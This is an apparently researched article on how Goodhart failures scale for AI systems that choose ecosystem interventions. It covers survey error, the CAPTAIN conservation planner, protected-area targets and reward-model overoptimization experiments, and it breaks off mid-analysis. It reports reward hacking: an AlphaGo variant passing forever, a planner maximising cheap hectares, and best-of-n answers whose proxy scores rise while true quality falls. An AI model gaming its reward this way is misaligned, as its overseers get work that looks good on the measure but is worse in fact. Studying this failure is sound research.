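# Which Goodhart failures grow worse as an AI that manages an ecosystem grows stronger

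## Proxies, the four Goodhart mechanisms and what "stronger" means

An ecosystem manager's goal might be the survival of native species or a wetland that keeps filtering its water. Managers can seldom measure such goals directly, because extinctions take decades and nobody counts most species. Instead, they track proxies, such as hectares of protected land, tonnes of fish landed per day at sea, or the money value of what a forest provides. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of the goal. An ecosystem optimizer is a system that chooses interventions in an ecosystem to raise a proxy.

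*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) traces Goodhart's law to the early 1970s, when central banks in several countries picked quantities that had moved steadily with inflation and adopted them as targets. In most cases the relationship then broke down. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart concluded that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

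The idea entered conservation through a dispute over how to measure biodiversity loss. In 2002 governments had pledged to slow that loss significantly by 2010, and scientists were developing indicators to judge whether they succeeded. One was the Red List Index, which tracks changes in extinction risk using the categories, from Least Concern upward, that the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) assigns to species. Newton (2011), in *Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss*, warned that an indicator loses its information once it becomes a policy target, and described two ways this could happen to the index. Targeting the index could change where conservationists direct their work, because an agency judged by it has a reason to favour species whose category it can change cheaply. It could also change how assessors carry out Red List assessments,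 which would damage the measurement itself. Newton presented both as risks and asked for safeguards against manipulation.

### The four mechanisms

Those two routes differ in kind, and a general account has to separate them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms. In the paper, G is the value of the goal in a given state of the world and M is the value of the proxy. A regulator who cannot see G accepts only states in which M reaches some threshold, and optimizes harder by raising the threshold.

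Regressional Goodhart needs only an inexact measurement. Selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for its errors, so the result falls short of the measurement. A nursery that collects acorns from the oaks with the heaviest crop in one autumn gets some good parent trees and some that had a lucky year. In the simplest model, the measurement M equals the true quality G plus random noise. Suppose that G and the noise both follow a bell curve with a spread of one unit. The top oak among 100 will then score about 3.5 units above the average, and its expected true quality will be half of that, about 1.8. The top oak among 10,000 will score about 5.4, with an expected true quality of 2.7. Searching more trees therefore widens the expected gap between score and true quality from about 1.8 units to 2.7, but it also finds a better tree on average.

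El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of over-optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, that is, on how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it harms the goal, and long tails make the strong one more likely.

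Knowing how a gauge errs can reduce regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) recommends a Bayes estimate, which combines the measurement with prior knowledge of typical values. In its example, the true quantity varies by about one unit, and the gauge always reads exactly ten units too high or too low, with equal probability. A reading of 9.3 then almost certainly means a true value of −0.7, and a reading of −8 means 2, so choosing the option with the higher reading would almost certainly mean choosing the worse one. The estimate is only as accurate as the prior knowledge, and calculating it is often infeasible for complicated problems.

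Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches states where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In a clear lake, a little more algae goes with more fish, but a lake fertilized to grow as much algae as possible loses its oxygen and then its fish. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In the first, the model was a simplification that fitted the ordinary range, such as a straight line through data whose curvature was too slight to notice. In the second, the world itself changes regime at some value *a*, so that the goal G equals the proxy M plus one constant below *a* and M plus a different constant above it. More data from the ordinary range can help to correct the straight line, but no matter how much the managers collect, it may contain no trace of the second regime. Demski and Garrabrant consider extremal failure especially hard to anticipate because weak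 optimization may show no sign of it.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy and a goal are correlated, but acting on the proxy does not produce the goal. For example, lichens grow where the air is clean, but transplanting them onto city trees does not clean the air. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three points where a regulator can intervene and break the link: a shared cause of the proxy and the goal, an intermediate step between them, or the proxy itself, as when a teacher changes the grades.

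Their statements about causal failure seem to conflict on whether better knowledge would help. They write that it requires no uncertainty and no mistaken understanding, and give the example of a builder who uses a good map of wind speeds to site windmills, but builds so many that they slow the wind. Later they attribute causal failures to a mistaken or missing understanding of causes, or to a lack of foresight. The two passages are consistent if "understanding" covers only the undisturbed world. The builder's map was right until the builder acted on it, and a model that included the windmills would have predicted the loss.

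In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with other aims manipulates the proxy. A landowner paid for every occupied eagle nest has a reason to report abandoned nests as occupied. Sometimes the regulator creates the motive by offering the incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story that the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In other cases the agent already had its own aims and arranges for them to coincide with whatever the regulator selects. Newton's second route, pressure on the assessors, would belong here. The four mechanisms often occur together, and an adversary can exploit the proxy by triggering any of the other three.

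### What AI does in ecosystems in 2026

Researchers who want a program to choose interventions, not just recognise animals in photographs, often use reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) explains that the designer specifies the possible states of the environment, the actions open to the system and the reward that follows each action. The system tries actions, usually in a simulation, and gradually learns a policy (a rule that gives an action for every state) to maximise the expected sum of future rewards. In one of the paper's examples, the state consists only of atmospheric carbon, economic output and the stock of renewable resources, so a policy cannot respond to the loss of a species. The actions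 are a carbon tax, subsidies for renewables and nature protection, and the reward is the distance from a set of planetary limits.

The reward is therefore a proxy by construction. Engineers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on its reward or test in a way its designers did not intend. Thomas and Uminsky mention a re-implementation of the Go program AlphaGo that learned to pass forever if the rules allowed passing.

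Most AI in ecosystem management takes measurements and leaves people to act on them. *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology* (Ammar, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists its products as detections, alerts, trends and prioritisation outputs. All 15 of the large environmental, conservation and development organisations interviewed for Reuters' *Environmental groups embrace AI, even as they warn of data centre impacts* (2026) used AI in some form. One of them, Save the Elephants in Kenya, had needed nine people and nine months to review about 200,000 aerial survey images. Trained models now complete similar analyses in hours, and the group found that human surveys had missed about a third of the elephants. On Floreana in the Galápagos, a network of cameras, traps and trackers helps rangers watch for invasive animals, while people plant seedlings and plan the return of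 lost species, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *How AI camera traps help restore Floreana in the Galápagos* (2026).

Programs that choose interventions mostly run in simulation or give advice. Planning software proposes which areas to protect, and RL agents set fishing quotas for simulated stocks. *Spread of Chronic Wasting Disease under Stochastic Environmental Conditions and its Control* (2026) applies deep RL, which uses neural networks, to a modelled outbreak of a fatal deer disease. *BoreaRL* (2025) provides a simulated northern forest in which agents alter the density and mix of trees and are rewarded for storing carbon and limiting the thaw of frozen ground. A fixed rule that aims for 1,000 stems per hectare scored 4.3 on the combined reward there, and the best learning method scored 8.5. Another learning method scored 4.7, but its lead over the fixed rule was well within the scatter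 between runs.

A few machines act in the field, including a submarine robot built to inject coral-eating starfish on the Great Barrier Reef and drones that seed mangroves in Abu Dhabi on sites AI helped assess. In *AI's role in tackling growing threats to nature on show*, Dennehy (2025) quotes the mangrove company's product chief, who calls its work a partnership between humans and machines and says it should stay that way.

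No AI system appears to run a whole ecosystem, and the nearest thing is a thought experiment. Cantrell, Martin and Ellis (2017) asked in *Designing Autonomy* whether a deep-learning system could sustain wild places without direct human intervention. They imagined a "wildness creator" that would work out its own strategies, which might include redirecting water, blocking artificial light or sending drones to cull invasive species. Yong reported in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for The Atlantic, that the three neither claimed such a system would ever be feasible at a meaningful scale nor recommended it. Evidence about strong ecosystem optimizers must therefore come from AI systems that optimize other things and from ecosystems that people have managed using proxy measures.

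### Four kinds of strength

An AI that manages an ecosystem can grow stronger in at least four different ways, so a single scale of strength leaves out too much. Theorists usually use a single scale, though. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on the amount of power directed at the proxy. Demski and Garrabrant suggest, as a rule of thumb and without proof, that as optimization grows, regressional failure appears first, then causal, then extremal, then adversarial.

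Search power is how many candidate actions or plans the optimizer compares and how hard it pushes the proxy. Quantilization, a method Demski and Garrabrant take from Taylor's 2015 work, shows why search power could matter. The method chooses at random among the best-scoring fraction *f* of a set of ordinary plans. If the average error across the whole set is known to be at most *c*, the expected overestimate is at most *c*/*f*. That limit is 2*c* for the top half of plans and 100*c* for the top hundredth. The actual error may be far smaller, but the guarantee weakens as the search becomes more selective.

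Model accuracy is how well the optimizer's model of the world predicts the effects of its own actions. This is a stricter standard than fitting past data well, as the windmill builder found. Reach is how much of the ecosystem the optimizer can change, and by how much, so an optimizer that only gives advice has no reach until someone acts on it.

Speed is the number of interventions the optimizer makes in one monitoring cycle, the time between successive measurements of the goal or of something close to it. If a program adjusts a wetland's sluice every hour and ornithologists count the breeding birds once a year, the program makes 8,760 decisions between counts. The same program would be slow in a tank where sensors reported the outcome every minute.

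A system can gain one of these without the others. CAPTAIN is planning software that learns by trial and error which cells of a map to protect. Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Value*, tested it on data for 583 marine species around New Zealand, with a budget of 17,000 cells. When the program chose 1,000 cells at a time, the simulation ended with four species classed as Endangered and 18 as Vulnerable, a less severe category. The researchers then used the same method to retrain it to choose 50 cells at a time, so that it could reconsider the remaining cells far more often. This simulation ended with no Endangered species and six Vulnerable ones, and each round of training took about six times as long. The comparison rests on a single training run of each version.

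The second version searched more finely, but its habitat model was no more accurate. Its reach was also unchanged, since the tool informs human decision-makers and does not carry out protection itself. It was not faster in the sense relevant here, because its steps do not correspond to calendar dates. The improvement is also in a proxy, because the categories are the model's own projections, on the same scale that underlies Newton's Red List Index. By contrast, the starfish robot acts directly on a real reef, where it can kill animals without comparing thousands of plans.

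The effect of a "stronger" AI on Goodhart failures therefore depends on which kind of strength grows. The claim to test is that extremal and causal failures grow with search power and speed, while regressional error may shrink. The first half is plausible because a wider search finds stranger states, and a faster actor can change an ecosystem a great deal before a measurement shows that the proxy no longer tracks the goal. The second half depends on better measurement and better models, since the oak example shows that search alone enlarges the shortfall. The claim includes no fixed prediction for adversarial failure, which depends on the strength of the other agents as well as the optimizer's. Evidence against the first half would be a case in which harder search or faster action left the link between proxy and goal intact, or one in which a more accurate model removed the failure while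 search power and speed kept rising.

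## Choosing protected areas: survey error, and coverage against impact

A conservation agency with money for one new reserve might survey 100 candidate sites, score each by what its surveyors find, and buy the site with the highest score. Rain may keep the birds quiet during a visit to one site, while a botanist may happen to take the right path at another. The highest score is therefore probably due in part to luck, which is called regressional error. If the survey errors meet certain statistical assumptions, one formula gives the size of this error.

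### Ranking sites by noisy surveys

Suppose that the true values of the sites and the errors of the surveys both follow bell curves, and that the errors have nothing to do with the values. Counting everything from its average,

expected true value = measured value × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation (SD). The formula comes from an ordinary regression line for predicting true value from measurement, whose slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the measurement. Independent errors increase the variance of the measurement but don't change the covariance, which is just Var(value). On average, a site's measured lead over the mean therefore splits between real value and error in proportion to their variances.

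The ratio is one half when both SDs are one unit, as in the oak example. The table shows the expected result for the top-scoring site, first with that survey and then with one whose error has an SD of 0.25 units.

| Sites surveyed | SD of error | Measured value of the best | Its expected true value | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
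| 100 | 0.25 | 2.58 | 2.43 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 3.97 | 3.74 | 0.23 |

The first two rows follow the same pattern as the oaks, where a wider search finds a better candidate but overrates it by more. Better surveys reduce the shortfall at 10,000 sites from 2.72 to about 0.23, but even with them the shortfall is larger for 10,000 sites than for 100.

Visiting each site 16 times and averaging the results cuts the SD of the error from 1 to 0.25, since the SD of an average falls with the square root of the number of visits. An agency that has the budget for 1,600 visits could make 16 to each of 100 sites and expect the chosen site to be worth 2.43, or visit 1,600 sites once each and expect it to be worth about 2.39. The reserve would be about equally good either way, but in the second case the agency would believe it had bought a site worth 4.77. That matters if it reports the figure to a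 ministry or stops buying because it thinks it has done enough. Averaging also helps only with errors that differ between visits. If every visit takes place by day, the survey will miss nocturnal frogs however many visits are averaged.

Correcting the scores with the formula changes the forecast, but it can change the ranking only if some surveys are more accurate than others. A site that scores 3 on a survey with an error SD of 1 has an expected true value of 1.5, and a site that scores 2 on a survey with an error SD of 0.25 has one of about 1.9. An optimizer that ranks raw scores would pick the first site, even though its expected value is lower. It will also tend to pick badly surveyed sites more often as the list grows, because those sites produce most of the extreme scores.

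Errors may also depend on the value of the site. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) covers the bell-curve case without assuming that error and true value are independent. If *a* is the variance of the true value, *b* that of the error and *c* their covariance, the ratio at high scores becomes (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*), which reduces to the formula above when *c* is zero. Suppose the error has half the SD of the true value, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, so that the ratio is 0.8 under independence. If surveyors overlook more species in the richest forests, the covariance is negative, and at *c* = −0.25 the ratio is 1, so the expected shortfall disappears. If they overcount in rich forests, the covariance is positive, and at *c* = +0.25 the ratio falls to 0.71.

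Majka and El-Mhamdi call the bell-curve case "benign" because the true value keeps rising as selection gets stricter, although the measurement becomes less useful for telling the remaining sites apart. If true value and survey error have equal spreads, the correlation between measured and true value is 0.71 across all sites, but only about 0.27 within the top ten-thousandth, according to an approximation that El-Mhamdi and Hoang derived. A shortlist from a noisy survey can therefore be excellent as a group even though its order is a poor guide to which sites on it are best.

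### When a few errors are enormous

All of this depends on bell curves, in which very large errors are extremely rare. With heavier tails, the outcome depends on whether Goodhart's law takes its weak or strong form, which the two papers define differently.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang keep only the top fraction of options by measured value and track how the correlation between measure and goal changes as that fraction shrinks. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation approaches zero and strong if it turns negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi instead call the law weak if the expected value of the goal stays below some ceiling short of its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. The two definitions can classify the same case differently, as with the power-law errors below.

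Suppose a site's true value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a heavier tail than a bell curve, stricter selection raises the expected true value only up to a plateau. Beyond that point, selecting sites with higher measured values doesn't change their expected true value.

Errors that follow a power law, where the chance of an error shrinks only as a power of its size, are worse. When an error has to exceed *x*, its expected excess beyond *x* is proportional to *x*. If the density falls as the power 3.5, the excess is two thirds of *x*. Suppose the agency accepts only sites that score at least 10. A worthless site needs an error of 10 to pass, and those that pass score 16.7 on average. A site worth 1 needs an error of only 9, and those that pass score 16 on average. So among accepted sites, the worse ones score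 higher on average. As the threshold rises, the expected true value first goes up, then drops sharply, and ends at the average for a site picked at random. This is strong Goodhart on the first definition, because the correlation between score and true value turned negative, but weak on the second, because the true value fell back to its average and not to its minimum.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang infer a rough limit on how selective a search should be under such tails. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, keeping fewer than about half of the options could be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is around 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the bell-curve example, picking one site in 10,000 was still worthwhile at a correlation of 0.71.

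Independent errors can remove the whole benefit of the search, but they cannot make the chosen site worse than a random one. That can happen only if the large errors fall on the bad sites. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which a low true value makes a huge error more likely. As the selection threshold rises, the expected true value sinks towards zero, its lowest possible value. Thinner tails made the decline faster in their example. If the density of the errors falls as the inverse cube of their size, doubling the threshold cuts the expected value to a quarter, and if it falls as the inverse fourth power, to an eighth. Judging the risk therefore requires knowing which sites get the large errors, as well as how thick the tail is.

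Neither paper deals with ecological surveys, so we can only infer which survey errors might behave like this. Errors that multiply an estimate are more suspect than errors that add to it. Surveyors often divide the number of animals they saw by the estimated chance of seeing one. Five sightings with a detection chance of 0.1 give an estimate of 50 animals, but if the chance is wrongly put at 0.01, the estimate is 500. Dividing by an uncertain number close to zero is a standard way to get heavy tails. Scaling up the count from one plot that happened to contain a flock, or applying a habitat model far outside the conditions where anyone collected data, could have a similar effect. A plain species count seems safer, because the list of species known from the region limits how large the error can be.

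The values of sites may have a heavy tail, with a few sites, perhaps seabird colonies, hundreds of times better than the rest. If the errors have a thinner tail than the values, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem shows that the measure becomes an excellent guide among the highest-scoring sites. An agency does not have to know whether the values or the errors have the heavier tail. It can survey the shortlisted sites again and use only the new scores, whose errors did not affect which sites were shortlisted.

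### CAPTAIN and systematic conservation planning

Agencies rarely buy just the single best site; they build networks of protected areas. The standard method for designing these networks, systematic conservation planning, sets targets for species and habitats, then searches for a set of areas that meets them cheaply or does as much as possible within a budget. *Advances in systematic conservation planning to meet global biodiversity goals*, by Giakoumi, Richardson and colleagues, gives its basic principle as complementarity, which means judging an area by what it adds to the others. For example, the two richest forests may contain the same 50 species, while a poorer marsh contains 20 that occur nowhere else. Marxan, a widely used program, uses a guided random search to find near-optimal sets. Newer exact solvers guarantee the best solution to the problem as stated, and are generally faster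 on simpler kinds of problem.

CAPTAIN, the planning software whose New Zealand test came up earlier, learns by reinforcement instead. In *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022) built a simulated landscape in which individual plants or animals die, reproduce and disperse while human disturbance grows and the climate warms. An artificial policymaker receives survey results and picks blocks of land to protect. Protection lowers the disturbance in a block and keeps it low, but does not affect the climate. For each block, a neural network receives a few summary numbers, such as how many of its species have no protection elsewhere, how many are rare, and how much of the remaining budget the block would cost. The network then returns the probability of protecting that block.

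To train the network, the program makes copies of it with small random changes and lets each copy manage a landscape from beginning to end. It then shifts the network towards the changes that earned more reward. In the main version, the reward counts the species that survive to the end.

The researchers tested CAPTAIN under three monitoring schemes in 250 simulated landscapes and compared each with a policy that protected blocks at random. With a complete and exact survey at every step, CAPTAIN protected 26% more species than the random policy on average. When the survey at every step recorded only presence or absence and included errors typical of volunteers, it protected 24.9% more. With a single complete and exact survey at the start, it protected 20% more. CAPTAIN beat the random policy in 97.2% of landscapes under both schemes with repeated surveys, and in 91.2% with the single survey.

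In these runs, relying on an accurate but outdated survey did more harm than using less accurate surveys that were kept up to date. Losing the abundance data and adding the volunteers' mistakes made the outcome about one percentage point worse, while losing the updates made it six points worse. The single-survey policy was the faster one in the sense introduced earlier, because it made all its decisions within one monitoring cycle. The result also limits where the formula for noisy sites applies, because the formula assumes that true value stays fixed during the survey.

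In one landscape that the researchers examined closely, CAPTAIN selected ten of 100 blocks. Some had only intermediate species richness, but together the ten held 447 species, more than any of 10,000 random sets of ten. Only 421 species survived to the end of that simulation, and Silvestro and colleagues attributed the loss to the changing climate.

They also compared CAPTAIN with Marxan. When both had to spend the whole budget in one step, CAPTAIN did better in 64% of the simulations and prevented 9.2% more species loss on average. When both protected one block per step and CAPTAIN received a new survey each time, it did better in 77.2% of the simulations, and species loss was 18.5% lower on average. The researchers then applied a version trained only in simulation to a map of 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar. The budget could protect at most 10% of the island's 22,394 squares,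 and the target was to cover at least 10% of every species' range. CAPTAIN met the target for all species in 68% of its runs, and Marxan did so in at most 2%. The protected squares covered a median of 22% of a species' range with CAPTAIN and 14% with Marxan.

These comparisons are less decisive than the percentages suggest. CAPTAIN trained on landscapes from the same simulator that produced the test, which gave it an advantage over Marxan. Marxan normally meets a target at the lowest cost, so the researchers had to adapt it to a fixed budget. The comparisons did not include the exact solvers, and Giakoumi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI's ability to solve a range of conservation problems "remains to be tested". The Madagascar test went outside the simulator, but it measured the share of tree ranges covered, not tree survival.

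The simulations are also weaker evidence about Goodhart's law than they might seem, because their reward was the number of surviving species, which is very close to what the planners want. The gap between proxy and goal lay instead in the difference between the simulator and a real landscape, which no simulated run can measure.

A newer design would let local people correct the plan. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, propose that CAPTAIN first draw up a plan from data on species, threats and costs. Residents would then choose between pairs of plans, mark hunting grounds or sacred sites on a map, or explain their objections in words. Software would turn these responses into a second reward, and a number called α would set its weight relative to the biological reward.

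The preprint, revised in August 2026 and not peer reviewed, warns against averaging the answers. Suppose one plan gives farmers a satisfaction of 10 and fishers 0, and another gives each group 4. An average favours the first plan. The preprint instead proposes maximizing the satisfaction of the least satisfied group, which favours the second. It also proposes testing the software on language models that play residents and officials before involving any residents, but stresses that this is calibration and no substitute for real people. It reports no experiments, so we don't know whether the method improves plans.

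If it works, residents will supply information that no species survey contains. But their answers are still a proxy, and people can influence them on purpose. The paper warns that the loudest or most digitally skilled groups could dominate the feedback. The rule that protects the least satisfied group also gives groups a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction, since doing so can shift the plan in their favor. This leaves the feedback open to adversarial Goodhart in a way that a count of surviving species is not.

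### Hectares protected and losses avoided

When Silvestro and colleagues rewarded CAPTAIN in the 2022 simulations for the number of protected cells, it bought the cheapest ones. It protected 27.6% more cells than the random policy but lost 13.6% more species on average. The learning algorithm, the simulator and the complete surveys at every step were the same as in the runs that saved 26% more species than the random policy, so the difference came from the reward.

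Species losses varied so much between landscapes that they did not differ significantly from those under the random policy, so the safer reading is that the extra area brought no detectable benefit to species. The framework also makes heavily disturbed land more expensive to protect, which nearly guarantees that a program selecting cheap cells will avoid it. The history of protected areas suggests that this often happens on real land too.

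In 2010 governments agreed on Aichi Target 11, which called for protecting 17% of land and 10% of the sea by 2020, in areas that were well managed, connected and representative of different ecosystems. In *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy*, Barnes, Glew and colleagues argue that countries concentrated on the percentages, which were easy to count. At least 40% of nations had reached 17% on land, but over the previous decade the network had become only slightly more representative of the world's ecosystems, and no more so than if governments had placed the new areas at random. They compare this to judging a health service by its number of beds without asking whether it has trained staff or whether the patients live. They attribute the problem to Goodhart's law and argue that a coverage target rewards large reserves on land that few people want for other uses. The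 successor target, which 196 countries have adopted, is 30% by 2030.

Protected areas should be judged by the difference that protection makes. *The mismeasure of conservation* (Pressey, Visconti and colleagues, 2021) defines this difference, called conservation impact, as the loss avoided plus the recovery promoted, relative to what would have happened without protection. *Making parks make a difference* (Pressey, Visconti and Ferraro, 2015) describes existing protected areas as "residual", meaning that they tend to occupy the parts of the land and sea with the least potential for farming, logging, fishing or mining. The impact studies it cites estimate that protection made a difference to at most 7% of the protected extent, which means, roughly, that no more than seven of every 100 protected hectares would otherwise have been lost.

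The failure here is causal, because the same features of the land lead both to its protection and to the survival of its forest. Steep slopes, poor soil and distance from roads keep loggers and farmers away, and they also make land cheap and uncontroversial to protect. Protected land may well have more standing forest than unprotected land for this reason, and someone who looks only at the map could wrongly conclude that protecting more land will save more forest. Declaring a reserve where nobody was going to clear the land changes its legal status but prevents no clearing. More accurate species surveys would not reveal the problem, since they record what lives in a place and not what would have happened to it without protection.

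An invented example shows what a stronger planner does with such an objective. An agency has $1 million to spend. Land on a remote plateau costs $100 per hectare, and land at the edge of a farmed valley costs $1,000. Without protection, farmers would clear 1% of the plateau land and 40% of the valley land over the next 20 years. Assume that protection always works and that a hectare in either place is equally good for wildlife.

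| How the agency spends the money | Hectares protected | Hectares of loss avoided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half on each kind of land | 5,500 | 250 |
| To protect the most hectares | 10,000 | 100 |
| To avoid the most loss | 1,000 | 400 |

A weak planner that finds only some of the cheap sites might end up near the first row. A strong planner finds them all and ends up in the second, protecting 82% more land but avoiding 60% less loss. The site measurements were accurate. Searching harder for hectares made the result worse because the more expensive land was also more threatened. If the cheap land had been the threatened land, searching harder would have helped.

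Planners can make the same mistake without ever mentioning area. Many plans aim to include a given share of every ecosystem at the lowest cost. Pressey and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that this can steer protection away from the expensive parts of an ecosystem, which have distinctive species and need help most. They cite studies over time in which protected areas became more representative while their bias away from the most threatened ecosystems grew or stayed the same. This evidence supports the mechanism but doesn't test the effect of search power. Silvestro and colleagues compared their area-maximizing policy with random choice rather than with a weaker area-maximizer, so the prediction that a better solver does more damage still rests mainly on the correlation between prices and threats.

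The example also shows that a better model fixes causal failure only if the objective uses the model's predictions. The planner in the second row would still buy the plateau even with a perfect forecast of where farmers will clear land, because its objective contains no term for clearance.

A larger budget, which is a form of reach, can make the failure less severe. Suppose the plateau has only 6,000 hectares and the valley has plenty. With $1 million, the hectare-maximizer buys the whole plateau and has to spend the remaining $400,000 in the valley. It avoids 220 hectares of loss, 55% of what was possible. With $2 million, it avoids 620 hectares, more than three quarters of what was possible. A 30% target could have the same effect in a country that runs out of worthless land, but it could also lead a government to declare reserves that it has no money to staff.

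### Planning for avoided loss

The direct solution is to change what the planner maximizes. For each site, the planner would estimate the chance of loss without protection, subtract the chance of loss with it, and multiply the difference by what the site holds. In the example, it would choose the valley. A planner with more search power would then find more of the sites where protection makes a difference, and it would no longer make the causal error that comes from counting hectares.

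Nobody can observe what would have happened to a reserve without protection. Researchers estimate it by matching, which compares each protected plot with an unprotected one that has, for instance, a similar slope, soil and distance from the nearest road. Barnes and colleagues suggest avoided deforestation, estimated by matching if possible, as a first measure for all forest reserves, with the evidence graded so that readers treat rough estimates with care. Matching can account only for factors that someone thought to record. It also relies on past data, while a planner choosing new reserves has to predict future threats.

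Regressional error also affects forecasts of loss. Among thousands of sites, those with the highest predicted loss will include many whose danger the model overestimated, and a wider search will find more of them. The formula for noisy surveys applies again, with predicted loss in place of the species count, and so does the warning about heavy tails. The planner can safely be more selective when more data support the forecast.

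An avoided-loss objective can also fail in ways that a better forecast of clearance inside the site would not fix. Farmers kept out of a reserve may clear the next valley instead, so the planner has to count losses outside the boundary too. An owner who learns that the agency pays for threatened land has a reason to apply for a logging permit. Reserves do little to reduce some threats. Pressey and colleagues give the example of the African elephant, whose survival depends on the demand for ivory as well as on parks. The objective also gives no weight to any value that it has no term for.

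The same authors concede that when little is known about threats or their effects, the best strategy may be to ignore threats and protect as representative a sample of species and ecosystems as possible. In the invented example, an agency that could not tell which land the farmers wanted would do better to buy some of each than to rely entirely on a bad forecast. It would avoid 250 hectares of loss instead of 400, but it would not end up with only the plateau.

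## Reward-model experiments: how the true score rises and then falls

To measure how search power affects a Goodhart failure, researchers need a fixed proxy, a search they can strengthen gradually, and the true value of whatever the search picks. The comparisons of reserve planners each lacked at least one of these. Language models provide all three, because one program can write thousands of answers to a question while others score every answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the measurement that later studies build on.

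### A large model in place of human judges

Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The developers then optimize the policy (the language model that writes the answers) against the reward model's score. That score is a proxy for human judgment, and paying people to check thousands of optimized answers would be expensive.

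Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and defined its "gold" score as the true quality of an answer. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies on 90% of these comparisons. The proxies were deliberately smaller than the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, and that using a gold model much larger than the proxy imitates this limitation.

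The simpler of the two search methods is best-of-*n* sampling. The policy writes *n* answers to a question, and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the program kept "A sponge" from ten answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers, it kept one that described a tornado, which had a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a lower gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it kept one about a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. Because the gold score can rise and fall like this on a single question, the researchers averaged over many questions.

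The other method is RL, which changes the policy itself in small steps so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.

Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy using *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one, averaged over the new policy's answers. It is zero if the policy has not changed, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on answers the old one would rarely have produced. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms, which gives 1.4 for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

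### The two curves

If the starting policy has an average gold score of zero, the gold score after optimization follows

best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

RL: *d*(α − β log *d*).

The researchers fitted α and β to the data separately for each method. In the best-of-*n* formula, α is the gold score's initial rate of increase, and β determines how quickly that gain shrinks. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The RL formula peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out. It cannot be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

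With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at a gold score of 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. The curve falls back to zero at *d* = 5, which would take around 200 billion. Best-of-*n* can therefore pass the peak quite easily, but it needs an impractical amount of search to undo the whole gain. RL doesn't have this limit, because each step starts from the policy that the last step produced, and KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

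The proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to *d*, so anyone who watched only the proxy would have seen steady progress both before and after the true score peaked.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. They then ran the search with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the proxy score rises while true quality stalls and then worsens, and this overall pattern is remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

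The distance *d* is unsuitable for comparing the two methods, because at the same KL, RL had both gained less and over-optimized less than best-of-*n*. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although RL's gold score peaked higher.

### Why a falling score suggests extremal failure

Gao and colleagues interpreted the two coefficients using Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms, and linked α mainly to regressional Goodhart. At first, the gold score rises more slowly per unit of *d* than the proxy score, and the difference between the two rates shows how much of the search goes into selecting for errors in the proxy.

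Ordinary regressional error cannot cause the fall, because under the formula for noisy surveys a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. The paper proves this for a bell-shaped true value with independent errors that are bell-shaped or very small. Since the gold score did fall, either the errors did not meet those assumptions or another mechanism was at work.

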